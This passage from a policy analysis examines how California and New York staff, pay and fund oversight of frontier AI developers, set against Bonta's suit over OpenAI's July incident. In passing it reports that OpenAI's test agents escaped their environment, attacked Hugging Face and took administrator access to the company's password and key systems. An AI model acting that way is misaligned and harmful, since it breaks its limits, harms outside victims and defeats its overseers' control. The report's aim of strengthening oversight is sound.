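Pusateri's point about other labs has some support. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several companies were investigating possibly thousands of similar events. One of the groups' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves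 lost money or property.

The argument could hurt OpenAI's defense as well as help it, though. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it hard to say that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But the company looks more reasonable if the other labs had no better solution. In either case, the argument would not excuse a false statement by OpenAI about its own oversight.

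A practice can be careless even if it is common. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain those models with written instructions. Bonta could argue that human monitors or a complete disconnection from the internet were sensible precautions, as the radios were.

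That argument is easy to understand, but the judge would need evidence to accept it. A radio was cheap and clearly useful to a tug. In this case, an expert would have to explain whether people can follow hundreds of agents acting at once, whether a disconnected test would still measure what OpenAI needed to know, and what each precaution would have cost. OpenAI can hire some of the world's best-informed people to testify, and the state may struggle to find independent experts who know as much.

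If the state won, it would need similar help to write an order more specific than the one that failed in the LabMD case.

### What the office knew about OpenAI before July

Bonta's lawyers already knew OpenAI, because the office had investigated the company's corporate restructuring for a year and a half before allowing it to go ahead. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office announced concessions meant to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that "safety will be prioritized."

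The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report. The committee can halt a release, but that power could not stop the July attack because the agents were running in a test. The complaint's caption does not include a claim that OpenAI broke the agreement. If the committee held its reviews, OpenAI may have met that requirement even though its agents escaped.

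Before the attack, a coalition of nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI issued a press release about OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. In it, the coalition asked Bonta to check whether the foundation's governance provided independent oversight. Its main concerns were conflicts of interest and charitable assets, and it does not seem to have predicted anything like the Hugging Face attack.

The agreement probably made it easier to start an investigation. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." But knowing whom to contact at OpenAI did not get the office the internal records it wanted. There is also no public sign that the office had learned from a year and a half of negotiations how OpenAI isolated its test models.

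SB 53 was supposed to provide an earlier warning. By July, OpenAI should have sent OES at least one confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it had agreed on a different schedule. The public does not know what any such summary contained or whether OES passed it on. The complaint's introduction refers to what OpenAI told the attorney general but mentions nothing from OES.

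A specialist reading such a summary might have asked whether the agents could reach the internet through any approved service, which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and whether a person would see an alert within minutes. These questions might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI knew far more than any state reviewer and still missed it. But nothing in the suit suggests that anyone in California's government was in a position to ask them.

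The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually easy for a consumer office to pursue. The victim noticed it and went public, the developer admitted what had happened, and there were detailed logs. Bonta also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems. Stanciuc reported that these included the system that stores its passwords and keys. That incident may have been more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, but it had no outside victim to report it.

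## Whom the states have hired for frontier oversight

A specialist could have questioned OpenAI's test environment before the July attack only if they were already working for a state. California and New York began advertising frontier oversight jobs only in spring 2026. By early December, three people were known to have joined or taken charge of this work: Cristy Phillips, from consumer and business enforcement; Marc Gilman, from corporate compliance; and Michael Chen, from AI policy research. None of them came directly from a team that trains or tests frontier models. Illinois, whose law is the newest of the three, does not appear to have announced any hires.

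### New York's enforcement lawyer and compliance lawyer

Attorney General Letitia James announced the ASSET Unit on November 17, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. She chose Phillips to lead it, who had been special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, which includes the bureaus for consumer fraud, antitrust and investor protection. According to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, the unit will stay in that division and work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology. It was still building its team in November, and James does not seem to have said how large it will be.

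Only one of the unit's main laws concerns frontier models. StateScoop lists several others, including a requirement that chatbots make reasonable efforts to respond to users who talk about suicide, limits on chatbot features for children, and bans on distributing harmful intimate images. The unit can also pursue companies over weak data security or undisclosed AI performers in advertisements, and it must help investigators elsewhere in the office. The same technologist could therefore have to work on both capability evaluations and consumer cases, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment.

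The Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Assistant Attorneys General* (2025) also sought lawyers with experience in information technology and consumer protection law for the neighboring bureau, at $83,594 to $178,463 a year. Such lawyers should be very helpful with subpoenas and deception claims. The advertisement did not mention weapons or model testing, but New York had no frontier law in force at the time.

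In September, James's office also issued an alert about a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The portal partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower clause in the RAISE Act by giving workers somewhere to send information, but it cannot protect them from dismissal. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees in the state, but many of the people who build frontier models work in California.

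The same article introduced Gilman, the first full-time hire at DIGIT, the office that will collect developers' reports. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California company whose software helps businesses record and review employees' messages and video calls. He is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. Compliance officers work out what a rule requires, set up procedures to meet it and keep records showing that the company has done so. Someone with that experience should be good at designing forms and deadlines, and at noticing when a filing doesn't answer the question.

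Gilman's job does not require him to judge a capability evaluation himself. The New York State Department of Financial Services' job posting, *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, describes a manager in charge of "AI experts, analysts, project managers, and other staff." Applicants needed ten years of relevant work, including three in technology roles, and three years of supervising people. They had to know about AI systems but did not need experience building or testing them.

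In August the department advertised for two assistants to Gilman. The policy assistant will manage the AI experts and needs three years in roles involving AI, according to New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). The operations assistant will oversee contractors and computer systems. For that job, New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) requires three years in technology roles. For either job, a law degree can replace six years of specialized experience and a doctorate can replace seven, so a lawyer gets nearly as much credit for a degree as a machine-learning researcher does.

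Both assistants will help review the reports and disclosures that developers file. This gives New York an advantage over California, where nobody has that job. But DIGIT's managers may not be in place when the law takes effect. Applications for Gilman's job closed on April 7, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced the appointment on September 21, more than five months later. Applications for the two assistants' jobs closed on September 17. If those appointments take as long as Gilman's did, New York will announce them in early March 2027, two months after developers must start reporting incidents.

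The department also does not sponsor employment visas, which could matter more than for an ordinary policy job because many AI researchers at American universities and companies are foreign nationals. A researcher who needs a visa can work for a frontier developer that sponsors one, but not for the office that reviews the developer's reports.

### California's policy researcher and two advertised jobs

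Of the three, Chen has the background closest to frontier AI. According to the author notes by Ziosi and colleagues, he was at the University of Oxford when he helped write *Trust but Verify* and is now at OES, which receives California's incident reports. The Carnegie report discusses how OES should sort those reports and how detailed frameworks should be, so Chen had thought about the agency's hardest decisions before he arrived. The notes do not give his title or duties. He is also only one person, and researching how to govern models is different from testing them.

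OES has other technical staff at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which tracks threats to the state's networks. The center's analysts could help trace how an AI agent got out of a test environment and into someone else's servers. They would have less experience judging whether a model had deceived its developer.

In spring 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office advertised two jobs connected to enforcing SB 53. One was for a technical adviser with at least three years of technical experience after college, at $114,000 to $153,000 a year. The other was for a technology attorney with a California law license, at $144,000 to $193,000. Both jobs could be done from San Francisco or Oakland, near several of the companies the law covers. The office does not appear to have announced who got either job.

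Applicants with three years of technical work could have very different skills. Someone who had spent that time attacking frontier models would be an excellent hire, but a website developer could help with logs and subpoenas and not with a disputed safety test. The application form could also automatically reject people who listed too few years of experience, including a new Ph.D. who knew more about frontier models than most other applicants but did not think to count doctoral research.

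The successful candidates would work alongside lawyers with many other responsibilities. According to a job posting carried by the National Association of Attorneys General, the office's consumer protection lawyers handle discrimination, online safety and AI. They bring civil and criminal cases, negotiate settlements, write briefs in other people's lawsuits and review bills that affect consumers.

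SB 69, Jerry McNerney's bill to build AI expertise in Bonta's office, would have let the attorney general meet its staffing requirement by "recruiting or training" specialists, according to a July 2025 summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill therefore might not have brought in anyone new. Training existing lawyers is cheaper and would work well for consumer cases, but a course is unlikely to teach a lawyer to tell whether testers got a model's best performance. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0, and the committee had no opposition on file, so legislators agreed that the office needed more expertise.

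California's Department of Technology, which recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, sought a full-time AI adviser whom a nonprofit would employ. According to the California Council on Science and Technology's *AI Science Advisor*, the adviser would join the department's senior staff and draw on outside scientists where appropriate. The job covered state AI policy in general. A similar arrangement could help an enforcement office bring in a researcher who wants to work for government without joining the civil service. The office would have to decide whether someone on a nonprofit's payroll could see confidential reports.

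### What the jobs pay

The states are offering good public salaries, but technical people can earn far more at the companies they would oversee.

| Job | Posted yearly pay | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser, California attorney general | $114,000–$153,000 | Help enforce SB 53 |
| Technology attorney, California attorney general | $144,000–$193,000 | Help enforce SB 53 |
| Assistant directors, DIGIT | $127,507–$160,911 | Run policy or operations under the RAISE Act |
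| Deputy director, DIGIT | $172,787–$213,995 | Lead the RAISE Act team |
| Chief AI engineer, California Office of Data and Innovation | $174,732–$194,892 | Build AI tools for the state |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI (December 2025) | $555,000 plus shares | Lead the company's work on catastrophic risk |

The salary OpenAI offered is about 2.6 times the most that New York offered its deputy director and 3.6 times the most that California offered its technical adviser. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was hiring a senior executive. But Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for less senior safety researchers commonly offered more than $300,000, not including shares.

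The top of California's pay range for the attorney is $40,000 above the top of the technical adviser's, even though the state already has many more good consumer lawyers than people who understand frontier models. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Chief AI Engineer* offers at least $174,732 to someone who will build software for the state, over $21,000 more than the adviser's maximum. The engineer's job is more senior, which explains some of the gap, but the posting also shows that California can pay a technical employee more when it creates a senior post.

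New York offers the same pay range for Gilman's frontier job as for a senior cybersecurity job, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Superintendent for Cybersecurity Intelligence* (2026). The required experience is very different, though. The cybersecurity applicant needs 14 years of leading or advising technical teams, some of which a degree can replace. The department could require this because cybersecurity has been a profession for decades, while hardly anyone has spent 14 years evaluating frontier models.

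Government offices can hire excellent people despite low pay. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to the federal center, advertised most of its technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $85,000 to $195,000), which is comparable to New York's ranges. The institute has recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI.

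The British institute could offer researchers advantages a state office cannot yet match, such as access to unreleased models, many technical colleagues and the money to run large tests. A researcher at DIGIT will mostly read what developers send. Some would accept lower pay for that work because their comments could lead to rules or a lawsuit. Others would want to test the models themselves, and New York may struggle to hire them at any salary it can afford.

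### How many specialists $9 million supports

New York's DIGIT reportedly has a budget of $9 million a year, close to the $10 million of the federal center that evaluates frontier models but only about a ninth of what the British institute gets. New York's commitment is serious by federal standards, partly because the federal center's budget is so small.

If DIGIT spends a quarter of its budget on computer systems, contractors, secure storage and access to models, it will have $6.75 million left for staff. If the average salary is $160,000, near the top of the assistant directors' range, and pensions, health insurance and payroll taxes add 60%, each employee will cost $256,000 a year and the office can afford about 26 people. If half of them are technical specialists and the rest are lawyers, analysts and managers, DIGIT would have 13 specialists.

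DIGIT could still afford nine specialists if it paid them $300,000 each. With the same 60% added, each would cost $480,000, which would leave enough for nine other employees at the original salary. Nine people who have tested frontier models would probably be more useful than 13 who have not. But the office would have to pay them far more than Gilman, their boss, and state pay rules might not allow that.

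If a dozen large frontier developers each produced one framework, four summaries of internal-use risk and four transparency reports a year, there would be 108 documents to read. Thirteen specialists who devoted half their working time to reading them could give each document about 100 hours. A consumer office that handles thousands of complaints could never give each complaint that much time. DIGIT's staff could compare every framework with the previous version, ask about missing tests and look for conclusions that the evidence does not support.

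Testing would use up the money much faster. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which is more than one and a half specialists cost DIGIT in a year. If DIGIT had to buy similar access for every investigation, the $2.25 million set aside for non-staff costs would pay for five and leave little for anything else. The British institute has a much larger budget and more than 100 technical staff. On $9 million, DIGIT can review documents carefully and perhaps repeat a few important tests, but it cannot run a laboratory on the British institute's scale.

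EconoTimes notes that large frontier developers pay for this oversight, so the office does not have to ask the legislature to take the money from schools or hospitals. The wider department, the New York State Department of Financial Services, already works this way. It said in legislative testimony that all its funding comes from the companies it regulates rather than the state's general fund. If a dozen developers shared the $9 million equally, each would pay $750,000, or 0.15% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe the fee.

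Fees from developers don't create the same conflict of interest as an auditor's fee, because a developer can replace an auditor it dislikes but has to pay DIGIT whatever DIGIT says about it. Companies could still lobby for a smaller budget, and the state could end up arguing with them over every new hire. Even so, fees are more dependable than a budget that competes with the rest of state government.

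### Chatbot cases and frontier cases in one unit

DIGIT's fees don't guarantee that the attorney general's lawyers will have time for a frontier case. In ASSET, frontier cases will compete with cases that have obvious victims.

Recent lawsuits show how strong that competition could be. Tech Policy Press reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

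An attorney general has understandable reasons to give a case like this priority over a quarterly risk summary. The people in the complaints have already suffered harm, and the office may be able to prevent more of it soon. Their families can also call the office, speak to reporters and testify to legislators. Nobody calls about an overconfident risk summary, and if staff put off reading it for six months, probably nothing will happen.

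A small unit could quickly run short of staff. If ASSET had ten lawyers and technologists, and each major chatbot lawsuit occupied four of them for two years, two lawsuits at once would leave two people to enforce the RAISE Act, investigate scams and privacy violations, and help the rest of the office. The new chatbot protections for children take effect in June 2027, five months after the RAISE Act does, so the unit will take on both kinds of work while it is still learning its job.

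Lawyers in a separate frontier unit might have little to do. The Department of Financial Services took more than three years to bring its first charges under its cybersecurity rules. Lawyers who waited that long for a frontier case would get out of practice at running investigations, and legislators might reasonably ask why the state was paying them. In a combined unit, they could work on chatbot cases against the same companies in the meantime.

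This argument works much better for lawyers than for technical specialists. A lawyer's skill at questioning witnesses will still be useful after a year of scam cases, but a specialist who spends that year away from frontier models will have missed several generations of them. The specialist may also leave, having taken a pay cut to work on catastrophic risk rather than scams. ASSET could reduce both problems by reserving one or two technical jobs for frontier work and letting the lawyers move between cases.

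New York's division of labor gives frontier oversight some protection. DIGIT's staff can keep reading reports while ASSET is busy with chatbots, and they can ask developers for explanations without filing a lawsuit. But if they find a serious violation, the case will have to wait until ASSET's lawyers are free.

DIGIT could become overstretched as well. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) describes Hochul's original plan as an office that would enforce a suite of AI rules. National Law Review reported that the office would coordinate work on online safety, social media and algorithmic pricing, in which software sets what customers pay. The jobs advertised so far all concern the RAISE Act. If DIGIT takes on these other areas too, the state will need to fund that work separately. Otherwise, frontier developers will be paying for the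 oversight of social media while getting less attention themselves.

In California, frontier oversight may currently be taking time from consumer protection instead. Bonta's senior consumer and privacy lawyers can't work on other consumer cases while they are arguing over OpenAI's test environments, and the office is still suing Meta and investigating xAI's chatbot. If OpenAI fights the suit for years, Californians with ordinary complaints about privacy or false advertising could get less help from the office.

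Other parts of state government also seem short of people, so an overworked office may struggle to borrow staff from them. In November 2026 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers published a survey of the officials who run state governments' technology. According to StateScoop, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. At least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but many of those officials lacked the staff, money or authority to oversee AI across their governments.

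The survey covers governments' own use of AI, such as answering questions from the public or processing forms. It does not measure how well attorneys general can investigate AI companies, and a state that spends little on AI for its own agencies could still have an excellent enforcement team. But agencies that use AI and offices that enforce AI laws want to hire some of the same engineers. California's Office of Data and Innovation is trying to hire one now, at a higher salary than Bonta's office offered its technical adviser.
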